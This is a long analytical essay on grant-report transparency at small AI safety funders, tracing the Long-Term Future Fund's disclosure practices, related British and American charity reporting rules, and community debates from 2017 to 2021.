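# Public grant reports, anonymous grants and transparency at small AI safety funders

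## What a small funder can disclose, and who reads it

A public grant report lists the grants a funder has made and sometimes explains them. Small funders in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have differed widely on how much these reports should contain. Much of the record comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled donation fund that opened in 2017, came to support mostly AI safety work and closed in August 2026. It was one of four funds within EA Funds, a project of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and time can do the most good.

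### How a pooled fund works

In a pooled fund, donors pick a cause and leave the choice of recipients to someone else. The *Effective Altruism Funds* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes the funds as expert-managed pools of money for regranting. People and organizations apply, and fund managers, often part-time, read the applications and recommend grants. A host charity, which legally holds the money, checks that each grant fits the fund's scope, serves a charitable purpose and carries no large risk of doing harm before paying it. Donors in some countries can deduct such a gift from their taxes even when the money goes to an individual, which they normally could not do if they paid that person directly.

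These funds make smaller grants than large foundations do. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* page gives the usual range as $5,000 to $100,000 and invites individuals as well as nonprofits and universities to apply. The funds also have few staff. In one 2021 round, the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, had three regular managers and a guest manager. It made 26 grants worth about $1.2 million, an average of roughly $46,000.

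The foundation Open Philanthropy announced two grants totaling $26 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism in a few sentences. A curious reader can look elsewhere for more, since the recipient has a website, a staff and audited accounts. A person working alone on a $40,000 grant may have none of these. The fund's own writeup could be the only public record of the project, and the donors who paid for it have no practical way to inspect the work. But explaining 26 small grants takes far more of the managers' time per dollar than explaining two large ones.

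### One grant at six levels of disclosure

Suppose a fund gives $40,000 to a researcher, R, for a year of independent work on detecting when a language model gives false answers on purpose. The table runs from the most disclosure to the least.

| Level | What the public would read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasons with doubts | R, $40,000, one year of research on deliberate falsehood in language models. R's two papers are careful. R has never worked without a supervisor, and one manager voted against. The chance of a useful result is about one in three. | Confidential references; the applications that lost out |
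| Short reasons | R, $40,000, same purpose. R's papers are careful and few people study this question. | The doubts, the dissenting vote, the odds |
| Database line | R; $40,000; one-year stipend for research on falsehood in language models. | Every reason |
| Anonymized description | A researcher with two papers; $40,000; a year's work on falsehood in language models. | The name, at least from strangers |
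| Aggregate total | Eleven research stipends, $430,000. | The topic and size of this grant |
| Nothing | No entry | The grant's existence |

With the full version, a donor can compare the forecast with the result a year later. Doing this over many grants tests the managers' judgment. The short version still shows what the managers value, but a donor can't tell which grants they were confident in and which they considered gambles.

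The public database that EA Funds launched in October 2022 lists the fund, project summary, grantee and amount for each grant. Readers can add up the spending on a topic or notice that a grantee shares an office with a fund manager, but the database doesn't explain why a grant was approved.

Anonymizing the entry removes that check on personal connections, and it may not protect R well. Few people work on any one narrow question in AI safety, so a colleague could probably identify R from the topic and the number of papers. A manager at EA Funds wrote in 2021 that the anonymous reports EA Funds had already tried were probably still more detailed than people would like.

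Reporting only totals solves most of that problem, but it also makes R's project indistinguishable from ten others, good or bad. At the lowest level of disclosure, the host charity, its trustees and its auditors can still see the payment, but donors have to trust the fund. If a fund doesn't want to make an unreported grant with its donors' money, it can pass the application to a private funder who doesn't report grants publicly.

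The ranking is a simplification, because a fund decides separately whether to publish the grantee's name and whether to publish the reasons for the grant. A donor learns more about the managers' judgment from an anonymized entry with two paragraphs of reasoning than from a database line with the grantee's name.

### The readers

Donors want to know whether the fund spends money on things they would endorse, and they often do not need grantees' names to judge this. One commenter told EA Funds that grants for personal mental health support would make them less likely to give to the LTFF, but added that other donors might feel the opposite. Total spending by category would have given both kinds of donor the information they needed.

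Applicants read reports to find out what a fund will pay for. EA Funds said that prospective grantees often asked about this, and it hoped the database would help them judge whether an idea was in scope. Short summaries are enough for that purpose, although an applicant with an unusual project would learn more from the fund's reasons for making a grant, and most from its doubts.

Other funders need more detail. If R also applies to them, they want to know R's name and the grant amount so that they don't pay for a year the first fund has already covered. They would also like to know the first fund's reservations, which could save them days of evaluation. The first fund can share much of this by private message instead of in a public report.

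R's future employers can find a public grant report, even though it isn't written for them. A recruiter who searches for R's name in five years may find a remark about working without a supervisor, written when R was new to the field. EA Funds cited worry about job prospects as one reason for making public reports optional in November 2021.

Critics look for favoritism and waste. In a small field, fund managers know many of the applicants, so critics can easily suspect that money goes to friends, and the suspicion is hard to answer. To test it, they need names and amounts more than the reasons for each grant. A database listing only recipients and amounts serves them nearly as well as a long report, while an aggregate total is almost useless.

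### Privacy and candor

Publishing the reasons for a grant can affect both the grantee's privacy and the evaluator's candor. The grantee may not want strangers to know about the grant, the salary it implies or the circumstances behind it. The evaluator has to decide whether to write down that the plan is vague or that the applicant is unproven, and may be gentler if the reasons will be published.

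The second effect, softened criticism, is harder to see because readers have no earlier version to compare with the published text. An Open Philanthropy page explaining $7.5 million in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism includes a note that the Centre's staff reviewed it before publication. Such a review is courteous and catches factual mistakes, but it also means that the evaluator drafts every criticism knowing that its subject will read it first. A blunt paragraph does more damage to a person at the start of a career than to a well-funded organization, so a considerate manager will probably trim it when writing about an individual.

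R can resolve the privacy concern by agreeing to a public entry, but the manager will still hesitate to write frankly about R. Leaving out R's name helps somewhat with both privacy and candor, but the details that make an assessment informative often identify its subject. A fund could also publish only the name and amount and keep its frank assessment internal. This would protect the discussion among managers, but donors would have no way to judge it.

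### The legal minimum in Britain and the United States

Charity law settles less about what a small funder discloses than a donor might expect. According to the footer of EA Funds' *Fund Management* help page, EA Funds belonged to Effective Ventures, a charity registered in England and Wales with a tax-exempt sister organization in the United States, so both sets of rules matter here.

British charities that prepare full accounts follow a Statement of Recommended Practice (SORP). The current version, the Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), applies from January 2026. A charity must give the total of its grants, split between individuals and institutions, and break its grants down by type of activity. It need not name individuals unless they are related parties, such as trustees or their close relatives. It must name institutions whose grants are material, meaning large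 enough to matter relative to the charity's spending, and give the total for each. The SORP sets no threshold in pounds for materiality.

Little of this is new. The Charities SORP-Making Body classes its 2026 changes to the grant-making rules as editorial. The 2005 rules did not require charities to give details of grants to individuals either, according to the *Charities SORP 2005 Information Sheet* from OSCR, the Scottish charity regulator.

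The SORP does not address research grants to someone like R, who has no institution. It defines a grant to an individual as one for that person's direct benefit, such as relief of hardship or an educational bursary. If a charity pays a person to carry out a research project, it should treat the money as a grant to the institution the person is connected to. A fund could plausibly treat R's stipend as support for an individual, which would keep R's name out of the accounts.

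A charity may also withhold an institution's name where disclosure could cause serious prejudice to the funder, the recipient or someone who works there. The SORP allows this only in exceptional cases and gives the risk of serious personal injury as a clear example. The charity must still state the number, total value and general purpose of the grants affected, and say that it is using the exemption. In *Grant making disclosures under SORP 2026* (2026), the law firm Wedlake Bell advises trustees to weigh materiality and risk, not convenience, and to record their reasons. A grantee's ordinary wish for privacy would therefore be a weak basis for the exemption, though a charity seldom needs the exemption for grants to individuals.

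A commenter on EA Funds' announcement about optional reports said that Effective Ventures listed all its grantees except individuals and those receiving less than £25,000, so an organization seeking more than that could not stay anonymous. The commenter was right that a serious-prejudice exception exists, but the charity chose the £25,000 threshold itself. Under its earlier name, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) grouped grants under £25,000 into one line at the end of its list of institutions for the year to June 2021. These grants totaled £174,808, or 2.5 percent of its institutional grants.

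A year later the cut-off had quadrupled to £100,000. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) reported grants below that amount as a single line of £5.7 million, or 15 percent of institutional grants. The same accounts, which cover the British and American charities together, list £11.9 million to 826 unnamed individuals and £3.0 million to "Other Effective Altruism organisations". These three lines make up about 41 percent of the year's £50.3 million in grants.

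The charity also did not apply its cut-off strictly. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) again has a line for grants under £100,000, but the list above it includes a grant of £21,866 to the Lead Exposure Elimination Project. For individual grantees, the report gives only that year's number, 224, and the total they received, £756,219. The figures cover all the charity's grantmaking, so a donor to the LTFF could not use them to work out what that fund did.

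American rules require more detail about grants to organizations, but they reveal no more about individual recipients. Most sizeable US charities file Form 990, a yearly public return, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity that completes the schedule's list of organizations to name every domestic organization that received more than $5,000 from it during the year. The charity must also give the address, the amount and a specific purpose; "educational" or "scientific" is not specific enough. Once grants to individuals in the United States exceed $5,000 in total, the charity reports each type of grant, the number of recipients and the combined sum, but no names. Grants abroad go on a separate form, Schedule F. According to the IRS, its general section applies once a charity's foreign activities exceed $10,000 in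 revenue or spending.

Grants to insiders face stricter reporting rules. For grant reporting, the IRS's *Form 990 Instructions for Schedule L* count members of a charity's grant selection committee, and their relatives, as "interested persons". A charity generally need not report a grant to such a person if it offers the same terms to everyone in the group it aims to help. This exception does not cover grants for travel, study or similar purposes, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. These rules partly address the critics' worry about friends of the managers, but friendship alone does not make someone an interested person.

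For R, the law in both countries requires roughly the aggregate level of disclosure, which adds one recipient to a count and $40,000 to a total. If the money went to a small research group instead, an American charity would have to name the group in its return. In the British accounts, the same grant, worth about £30,000, would have been above the cut-off in 2021 and below it in 2022.

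## From almost no reporting to detailed reasons for every grant, 2017 to mid-2019

EA Funds opened to donors in February 2017. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, ran two of its funds, the LTFF and the EA Community Fund, by himself alongside his main job. Over the next 17 months, the LTFF publicly reported only one grant, about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. Over $1 million remained unspent.

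### The complaint of July 2018

Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the effective altruism community who had not given to the funds, argued against this on the EA Forum in July 2018. Much of his argument built on earlier posts by another member, Henry Stanley, who had pointed out that the funds held donations as cash, earned no interest on them and gave no date for spending them. Effective altruist organizations had said they valued a donation received a year later 12 percent less than the same amount today. By that measure, leaving $1 million idle for a year costs the eventual recipients about $120,000.

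The silence bothered Gaensbauer at least as much. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then ran EA Funds, and in April 2018 the person responsible for them there had promised a post on planned improvements within a couple of weeks. A colleague had told Gaensbauer by email to expect plans before July for more grants, updates and transparency. Neither the post nor the plans had appeared when Gaensbauer wrote on July 22.

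CEA's description of the LTFF was also misleading. On the fund's page, CEA warned donors who preferred established organizations that Beckstead, the manager, would probably keep funding newer ones. Yet Beckstead had written in an April update that he did not review unsolicited proposals for small new projects, because he had no time to vet them and a badly vetted project could do harm or crowd out a better one. He planned to support organizations he already knew and to make grants about once a year. He referred small projects to EA Grants, a separate CEA program, which was closed to applications. Gaensbauer asked CEA to publish a new plan and appoint more managers, and urged people to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until something changed.

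Beckstead replied in the comments that he had just recommended grants that would use up all the money. He had made few grants before then because Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the ones he liked, and he had focused on his work there because it had far more to give. He regretted that the fund's page said "likely" instead of "may". He did not plan to change the focus or frequency of his grants, but he agreed that a manager with more time would be preferable if CEA could find a suitable one.

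This is hard to fault as an account of how one person should divide his working week. Gaensbauer accepted it, said Beckstead had not acted in bad faith, and blamed CEA for not keeping donors informed. Donors had less reason to be satisfied, because the LTFF was adding little if Open Philanthropy would pay for most of what the manager liked. They could have worked that out a year earlier if anyone had told them.

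The new grants, public by early August, drew more criticism. The two funds gave more than $1 million to five well-known organizations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does AI safety research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Both funds explained their grants with nearly the same text, one paragraph and four bullet points. Gaensbauer posted a comment from an anonymous reader who wondered whether the explanation was a joke or "a calculated insult" and thought anyone with a passing knowledge of the field could have written it in three minutes.

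The rationale was so brief that readers also had to guess at motives. One suspected an anti-academic bias, because Beckstead had ruled out university recipients with little explanation. An administrator at an Oxford research institute replied that Oxford's rules would have prevented the uses Beckstead had in mind, such as paying for staff childcare. Another reader noticed that the grants were 10 to 15 percent less than the balances reported in March. CEA explained that the balances had included money it expected to receive, including several large "testing" donations that were never paid.

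### A committee with time to explain itself

That autumn CEA handed the LTFF to a committee of unpaid managers, chaired by Matt Fallshaw, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. CEA expected a group to put more total effort into finding and vetting grants, draw on wider networks and have more capacity to publish detailed writeups. It scheduled three grant rounds a year and said the new teams would publish their reasoning with their first grants in November. The Global Development Fund kept its single manager, and CEA described it as "something of a control group".

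The first commenter welcomed the change but wanted CEA to admit that critics had foreseen the problems long before. A CEA staff member agreed that feedback from donors and the community had largely inspired the change.

A philosopher of science asked what qualified these five people to judge research grants. The philosopher argued that medical funders ask researchers in the field whether a vaccine project's methods could work, rather than judging the project sound because they like its goal. Fallshaw replied that he had chosen the team for its intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that it would consult outside experts when it didn't know enough. The philosopher didn't think that was enough. Because the committee had no formal peer review, it had to rely more on its published reasons to persuade donors that it was choosing well.

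### The April 2019 report

The committee opened applications for about a month in early 2019, then reopened them for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. It recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 from almost 100 applications and published the list with reasons on the EA Forum as *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019).

The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation, if they had time. The explanations were uneven. A $17,900 workshop on careers in AI governance got two sentences. The reasons for three $30,000 research grants were nearly identical: the manager thought the research direction was promising and had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with the grantee. For one of the three, the manager disclosed having co-founded a company with the grantee. For Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, the committee mostly reprinted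 its four-sentence comment from the previous round.

Habryka wrote 14 of the explanations, by his own count, and they contain most of what people remember about the report. He thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, both to the organizations they supported and to those they turned down. So he tried to explain what had actually convinced him, what worried him most, and enough of his general thinking for readers to predict his later decisions. He wrote that "more publicly defensible" arguments existed for some grants, but he gave his real reasons instead and apologized that they were often hard to fit into a few paragraphs.

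Reporting the true reason for a grant is more useful to readers than reporting one that is much easier to defend. Suppose a manager funds a workshop because two trusted friends came back from the last one thinking more clearly, but writes that the field has a shortage of workshops. Readers can check whether the shortage exists, but they don't learn what will persuade the manager next time, and an applicant who takes the shortage seriously will prepare the wrong application.

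Habryka published his doubts even about the largest grant, $150,000 for CFAR. He reported that all of its founding staff had left, that it was struggling to attract talented people, and that its current staff seemed unexcited by the introductory workshops he valued most. He was unsure it could repeat its past impact. He recommended the grant anyway because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser while it looked into its own mistakes over a community dispute, and might have had to let people go without the money. He also disclosed, in an edit to the post, that LessWrong, the discussion site he ran, received operational support from CFAR in a way that technically made him a CFAR employee.

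He was just as open about Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It had asked for $150,000 and he recommended $70,000, explaining that nobody worked on the project full-time and that he doubted it would do well until somebody did. An organization can learn from such an explanation what it would need to change to get the rest of the money.

Readers could still mistake one manager's reasons for the committee's. When a commenter asked how the managers had made their decisions, Habryka said they had tried two methods. They first voted on applications, but this seemed to favor grants that everyone thought were vaguely good but that excited nobody. They then let each manager direct 15 percent of the budget more or less alone, unless a colleague vetoed the choice, and propose uses for another 45 percent. The two methods produced almost the same list. Habryka stressed that his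 writeups covered only his own part of the assessment. When people asked why Ought should get $50,000, he said he had been among the least involved in that grant and that they would need to ask Wage.

Habryka also offered public feedback to rejected applicants who asked for it. One of them, the EA Hotel, gave people free or cheap lodging in Blackpool, an English seaside town, while they worked on altruistic projects. Habryka liked the idea but thought its founders had been too eager for press coverage. The founder replied that they had never sought any, that *The Economist* had run its piece over their objections, and that a *Times* reporter had turned up at the door with a photographer. Habryka added a note saying he now thought his criticism was mostly false. If he had kept the criticism in an internal file, the mistake could have continued to count against the hotel.

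When asked for a list of applicants who had narrowly missed out, he declined to name applicants without their permission and suggested that future application forms could include a box for agreeing to be named.

### One writeup: a novel for olympiad participants

The most debated recommendation was for $28,000 to give young mathematicians printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The book is a long work of fan fiction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. About 650 participants in two contests were to receive it as a prize, roughly 200 at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv in 2019 and 450 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg in 2020.

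Habryka's explanation is nearly a thousand words long and breaks the case into three questions. The plan needs a good answer to all three, so a reader who rejects any one answer can reject the plan.

He first wrote that many of the most capable people in his community, including some of the round's grantees and some of the fund's managers, had come to it through the novel and credited the book for how they approached their work. He also argued from the content. The characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop ideas that fail. The plot depends on real scientific findings, and an attentive reader can work out the ending in advance. The writeup does not address an obvious weakness in the first argument, which is that community members can easily see the people who loved the book and joined, but not those who read it and were indifferent.

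Next he asked whether olympiad participants were the right audience. He thought the contests selected strongly for intelligence and somewhat for conscientiousness and creativity, and that teenagers who had not yet chosen a university could still change direction. Many participants were minors, so he considered whether the approach respected their independence. He relied on the organizers, who would hand out the books and had long experience looking after young people.

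Habryka called the team's ability to carry out the plan "the weakest link in the argument", because he had little information, did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement. He was reassured because he understood that the team was coordinating with SPARC, a summer program for mathematically gifted students, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the book. He also thought little could go wrong.

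Commenters criticized all three parts. In the longest critique, a commenter argued that there was no evidence the grant was among the best uses of $28,000 for the long-term future. The critic said that the novel, at up to $43 a copy, cost more than several books about effective altruism, that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would have been free, and that Olympiad medalists could already reason. The critic also warned that a newcomer who came across the grant would be "utterly disenchanted" with the movement, and objected that the team had promised books to the organizers before it had any money.

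The applicant replied that there had been no promise and that the organizers had only been asked whether they would accept the books if a sponsor was found. The organizers had read the novel, and the applicant doubted that they would have handed out a book about effective altruism. The $43 was an upper bound on the cost of a set of four hardcovers, about 2,000 pages in total.

Others worried that such a large gift would put teenagers off, and suggested printing only the opening chapters or splitting the text into six volumes. The applicant said there was no time to change the Kyiv plan but promised to consider the advice for Saint Petersburg. Several people defended the giveaway, and one called it among the safest bets on the list. Another commenter did not object to the giveaway but thought that posting grant information like this at all was the real danger to the movement's reputation.

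Habryka held to his view that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will do the most good, even when the evidence is hard to pass on to others, and then work hard to explain as much of it as they can. He also said that a long writeup about an odd-looking grant lets donors decide whether to support a fund that makes such grants. His reply answers the complaint about openness better than the complaint about evidence, because the critic had wanted a stronger case for the novel over cheaper alternatives and the writeup never compared them.

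Private donors, who had no obligation to report the results publicly, ended up funding two of the LTFF recommendations that commenters had attacked hardest. One was for the books. According to the fund's official payout report, *April 2019* (2019), a private donor funded that project before CEA had decided whether to approve it. The other was $20,000 to an individual, which CEA turned down because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, but CEA judged it to be outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor funded it instead. The final total for the April round was $875,150 to 21 grantees.

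Years later, Mikhail Samin, who had organized the Russian printing, disputed a detail of the novel's writeup. He had started a forum thread called *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR* (2025), about a separate project that sent the book to prizewinners without money from the effective altruism movement. In that discussion he denied that his team had coordinated with the grant's applicant, and said he had been surprised to learn of the grant in 2019. If he is right, and he was well placed to know, one of the two reasons Habryka gave for the weakest step in his argument was false. Samin could dispute it nearly six years later only because Habryka had written down what he was relying on. Samin also thought the applicant should have returned most of the money, since the 2020 olympiad did not take place as planned.

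### The comments

After the report had drawn more than 180 comments, one reader tried to work out how many of the grants would not have been made without the fund. Three grants, totaling $250,000, went to CFAR, MIRI and Ought, established organizations that donors could have found on their own. The other 20, worth $673,150 or 73 percent of the money, went to people and projects that individual donors and large foundations would probably have missed.

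The reader then searched the comments for grants that several people had questioned without getting a satisfactory answer, and found four, worth $138,000. Leaving those out, 16 grants worth $535,150 were both distinctive and free of repeated dispute. About 15 percent of the recommended money was therefore seriously contested, which is less than the tone of the discussion might suggest. This figure measures only controversy. Critics have little to dispute when a grant is explained in two sentences, and commenters may have passed over some grants because they could not tell what was wrong with them.

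Many readers were delighted. One disagreed with some of the decisions but thought "significantly more favorably" of the fund because of the detail. Another said the report gave them much more confidence that the money would reach small projects that donors would struggle to find. This was close to what Gaensbauer had found missing the year before. A third found it more transparent and informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing long analyses of the groups it recommends.

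Other commenters were hostile, and much of their criticism drew on Habryka's candid writeups. The committee had written that Ought was short of good hires more than of money, so a critic asked why it should receive $50,000 instead of $15,000. Another commenter quoted two of the doubts Habryka had listed about CFAR and asked why the grant was so large and came without conditions. Habryka replied that CFAR's past impact easily justified its cost, and that he disliked conditional grants because they tempt an organization to do the minimum required and hide the rest. A less candid writeup would not have prompted this useful exchange.

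Some comments had no such value. An anonymous commenter mocked several grants and ridiculed one grantee's personal circumstances, which Habryka had quoted from the application. Another commenter complained that the discussion was becoming unhelpfully personal and proposed that people state the rule they wanted managers to follow, such as recusing themselves from grants to friends. Individual grantees had the most to lose. Habryka could defend his judgment at length and had some standing in the community, whereas a grantee who replied would only draw more attention to the remarks.

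### Would criticism put an end to candor?

The reader who had compared the report favorably with GiveWell's also warned that Habryka now had to defend 14 detailed explanations against commenters who were often uncharitable and sometimes rude, and that any manager watching would conclude it was safer to write less. The reader asked people who valued transparency to put their questions politely, make them easy to answer and leave out the unimportant ones. Someone else agreed and thought the damage had already begun, saying that EA Funds had found it hard to recruit managers with both the skill and the time, partly because of how people had treated the previous ones.

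A third commenter predicted that harsh threads would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, more so from publishing their reasons, and most of all from answering comments. The commenter added that grantees might refuse to let anyone discuss their evaluations in public, and compared some of the critics to a parent who, when a grown child finally calls, answers "why don't you ever call me?"

The argument has some force because critics end up punishing the managers who are more open. A manager who publishes 14 long explanations gets a separate argument about each, while one who publishes nothing gets only the occasional complaint about silence, as Beckstead did. Managers who care about their time and reputations will learn to write less, even if every critic sincerely wants more transparency.

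One commenter, a possible future applicant, disagreed, arguing that nobody improves without criticism and that people who direct so much of a movement's money need to hear all of it, including objections made in bad faith. The commenter suggested that the community could make this easier by praising people who open themselves to scrutiny. Someone replied that the thread, with over a hundred comments, already had plenty of criticism, and that managers learn more from a few objections with reasons attached than from many quick reactions.

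Habryka sided partly with the critics. He did not want people to hold back a gut reaction until they could turn it into a policy proposal, since many sound objections start out vague. He later qualified this, saying that people should describe what they had noticed and how it struck them before passing judgment. After things had calmed down, someone asked how he felt about the episode and whether this level of detail was sustainable. He said he was "quite happy" with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well, but left sustainability for a longer retrospective, which he was then too busy to write.

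Habryka's answer counts against the strongest form of the warning, since he took most of the abuse and did not regret inviting it. It is weaker evidence about other managers. Even the worried commenters had noted that he was unusually willing to argue with strangers, and his colleagues, who wrote much shorter explanations, largely stayed out of the thread. If the practice depends on one manager's tolerance for abuse, it may end when he loses enthusiasm for it.

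### The hours

Time may have been a bigger constraint than concern about rudeness. Habryka estimated that the round took the committee about 80 hours of overhead, but he did not say how much of that was writing. The five managers were unpaid and had other jobs. Three of the grants Habryka wrote up were for forecasting, but he had no time to set out his general views on forecasting projects and promised a separate post instead. Several rejected applicants waited weeks or longer for the feedback he had offered them.

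The time Habryka spent explaining his decisions could also have gone to assessing unfamiliar applicants. He estimated that properly assessing an applicant whom nobody on the committee knew took at least five hours, and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer look at the case. In ten hours of writing explanations, he might instead have assessed one or two such applicants. He admitted that he had turned down plans that seemed good because he could not spare that time, and that this was probably why so many of the successful applicants had some past connection to the managers. Commenters who disliked the fund's reliance on personal networks and also wanted long answers to their questions were making two demands on the same limited time.

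Some of them saw this and proposed paying for more. One suggested spending about 5 percent of the fund's money on staff, including a secretariat to run the application rounds, answer routine questions and coordinate the public reports. For a round of this size, that would be about $46,000. Another thought the fund should pay whoever answered the public, so that the community did not depend on goodwill. Habryka doubted that a salary would change his own behavior, since he and most of his colleagues already put nearly everything they had into such work. He was more interested in a part-time assistant to help with writeups and check on past grants.

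Those checks were the weakest part of the system, and without them donors could not compare forecasts with results. When a commenter asked how the fund would follow up, Habryka said the managers did not have the capacity to do it regularly. He expected to review a grant when its recipient applied again. Such a review happens when money is at stake, but it misses people who never reapply, and they may well include those whose projects failed. A few grantees published their own follow-ups. The organizers of a biosecurity summit, for instance, later wrote a retrospective and linked it under the report.

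The managers kept up the practice for at least one more round. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), they gave reasons for grants to 13 recipients totaling $415,697, and again noted that the length of each explanation depended partly on how much time its author had. They also wrote up a second $150,000 recommendation for CFAR, which the fund did not end up paying. The harsh reception in April had plainly not stopped them from explaining their decisions, though by November 2019 their writeups were much shorter.

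## Shorter writeups as grants multiply, late 2019 to 2021

On January 5, 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund posted its November 2019 report on the EA Forum with the word "short" in the title. The 15 grants add up to $466,000, although the fund also reported a total of $471,000. Most of the explanations are a paragraph or two. Habryka (2019), who wrote all of them, said that internal restructuring, discussions about the fund's scope and work on fundraising had left too little time for the usual detail. He planned to follow up with longer explanations "in a few weeks".

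A short entry could still be useful. Habryka wrote fewer than 100 words about Roam Research, which makes a note-taking tool, but he said the fund did not plan to support the company again, because it could probably attract outside money. The company and other funders therefore knew what to expect. Several other entries were based mainly on recommendations from people the managers trusted, which an outsider could not check.

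Readers who commented on the forum copy of the Long-Term Future Fund post did not seem to find it too short. One congratulated Habryka on "another lengthy write up" and asked who should fund small and medium-sized organizations. Habryka replied that groups of two to six people were often too small for large funders to bother with, and that the fund might support some of them for longer if it found good ones. Another reader noticed that the list described a grant for work in the British Parliament as fiction writing, and Habryka corrected it.

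The longer explanations Habryka had promised for November had not appeared by the next round, and he does not seem to have ever published them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he said the pandemic had upset his plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add at the margin. He put the chance that he would write longer explanations for that round or the next at about 40 percent.

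Habryka's loss of enthusiasm probably mattered more to donors than the missing writeups. He was one of the people who knew the fund best, and he now had doubts about its marginal value that he had not explained. Someone asked about this when Long-Term Future Fund managers took questions on the forum in December 2020. Habryka eventually answered that he had written a "long rant" for his colleagues that was far from publishable, and that the fund kept changing faster than he could revise the rant. By then he was more excited about the fund than he had been in a long time, but he still did not share the explanation.

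### Words per grant

The table shows roughly how many words the managers wrote per grant. Each estimate is the number of characters in a report's writeups divided by 6.2, about the length of an English word plus a space, and then by the number of grants. The counts include text quoted from applications and earlier reports.

| Report | Grants | Total | Words per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 23 | $923,150 | about 570 |
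| November 2019 | 15 | $466,000 | about 150 |
| May 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | about 600 |
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | about 105 |

Writeups became detailed again in 2021. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the managers warned applicants that many of the entries were "very detailed". The fund's three regular managers and three temporary "guest managers" all wrote explanations, so the practice no longer depended on Habryka. Some explanations went well beyond the grant in question. Adam Gleave, for example, wrote that for an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, he would gladly pay $50, lean towards paying $100 and lean against paying $200. An applicant who wanted money to free up research time could use those figures to guess how a request would fare.

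Bergal, Habryka and colleagues repeated the warning about detail in *July 2021*, a report on 18 more grants worth $982,469, and admitted that it was "substantially delayed". The fund had meanwhile replaced its application rounds with rolling applications, which probably made it harder to set aside a quiet period for writing.

The Long-Term Future Fund published its report on late 2021 in August 2022, more than seven months after the period ended. Asya Bergal, who by then chaired the fund, attributed the shorter writeups to "more grants and limited fund manager time". She still thought public explanations were valuable, but expected future reports to have one sentence for most grants and more for large or especially interesting ones.

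The number of grants explains little of the drop. The late-2021 report covers about a quarter more grants than the May report, but the managers wrote about 3,600 words on them, compared with 16,000 in May. If they had written 16,000 words again, each grant would have received about 475. Lack of time is the better explanation. According to Bergal, the fund's grantmaking kept growing in 2022, so time spent explaining old grants that year delayed decisions on new ones. The November 2019 report also fits this explanation, since it had fewer grants than the April report and much shorter writeups.

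Writeups in the late-2021 report also varied widely around the average. At least nine grants, all under $23,000, had only a one-line description. One manager gave reasons for all seven of his grants, while another gave no reasons for six of her nine. A $90,000 grant for six months of AI alignment research got a single sentence of explanation.

The writeup for a $50,000 grant to the Center for Election Science, on the other hand, ran to about 500 words. The Center promotes approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. It had received the same amount in September 2020, when a different manager explained the grant in about 165 words and raised hardly any doubts. The longer writeup argued that most local governments matter little for the long-term future, and that the Center's best chance of lasting influence was to show that approval voting works, so that countries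 or new international institutions would adopt it. Although it appeared in the report with the shortest writeups, this explanation would have been far more useful to a donor trying to decide whether the grant belonged in a fund for the long-term future.

### What a short entry left out about AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out AI safety research in teams, received four grants from the fund between April 2019 and May 2021. Habryka wrote up all four, so differences between authors don't complicate the comparison.

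He wrote about 600 words on the first grant, of $25,000, in the Long-Term Future Fund report of April 2019. He had heard good things from participants but was not sure he had seen significant results. He also worried about personal conflicts at a long residential event, and wanted to talk to the organizers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal. He recommended one in August 2019, but called it the grant he was most uncertain about that round. His biggest concern by then was that participants got too little feedback and mentoring.

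In November 2019, Habryka wrote just 61 words about the camp's third grant, of $29,000, and did not mention mentoring. He said that the reasoning was mostly the same as before, that more past participants had responded positively, and that he now thought events of this type were more important than he had assumed.

He explained the $85,000 grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report by quoting long passages from the two older explanations and adding about 300 new words. He had surveyed some past participants and talked to several who had gone on to do promising work. As far as he could tell, the lack of mentoring had not improved much. He recommended the grant anyway because some alumni reported very large benefits, none reported serious harm, and there were few similar events for newcomers.

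Anyone who looked up the August report could have found the worry about mentoring, but could not have told from the November entry whether it had gone away. It had not, and donors did not learn this until 2021. A fund can reasonably refer back to its old reasons when it renews a grant, but one more sentence about mentoring would have made the short entry much more useful.

The May 2021 report's word count also overstates how much new reasoning it contains, because Habryka quoted old text for several grants that round. Reusing text takes a manager almost no effort and saves readers from searching through earlier reports.

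### How much time the explanations cost

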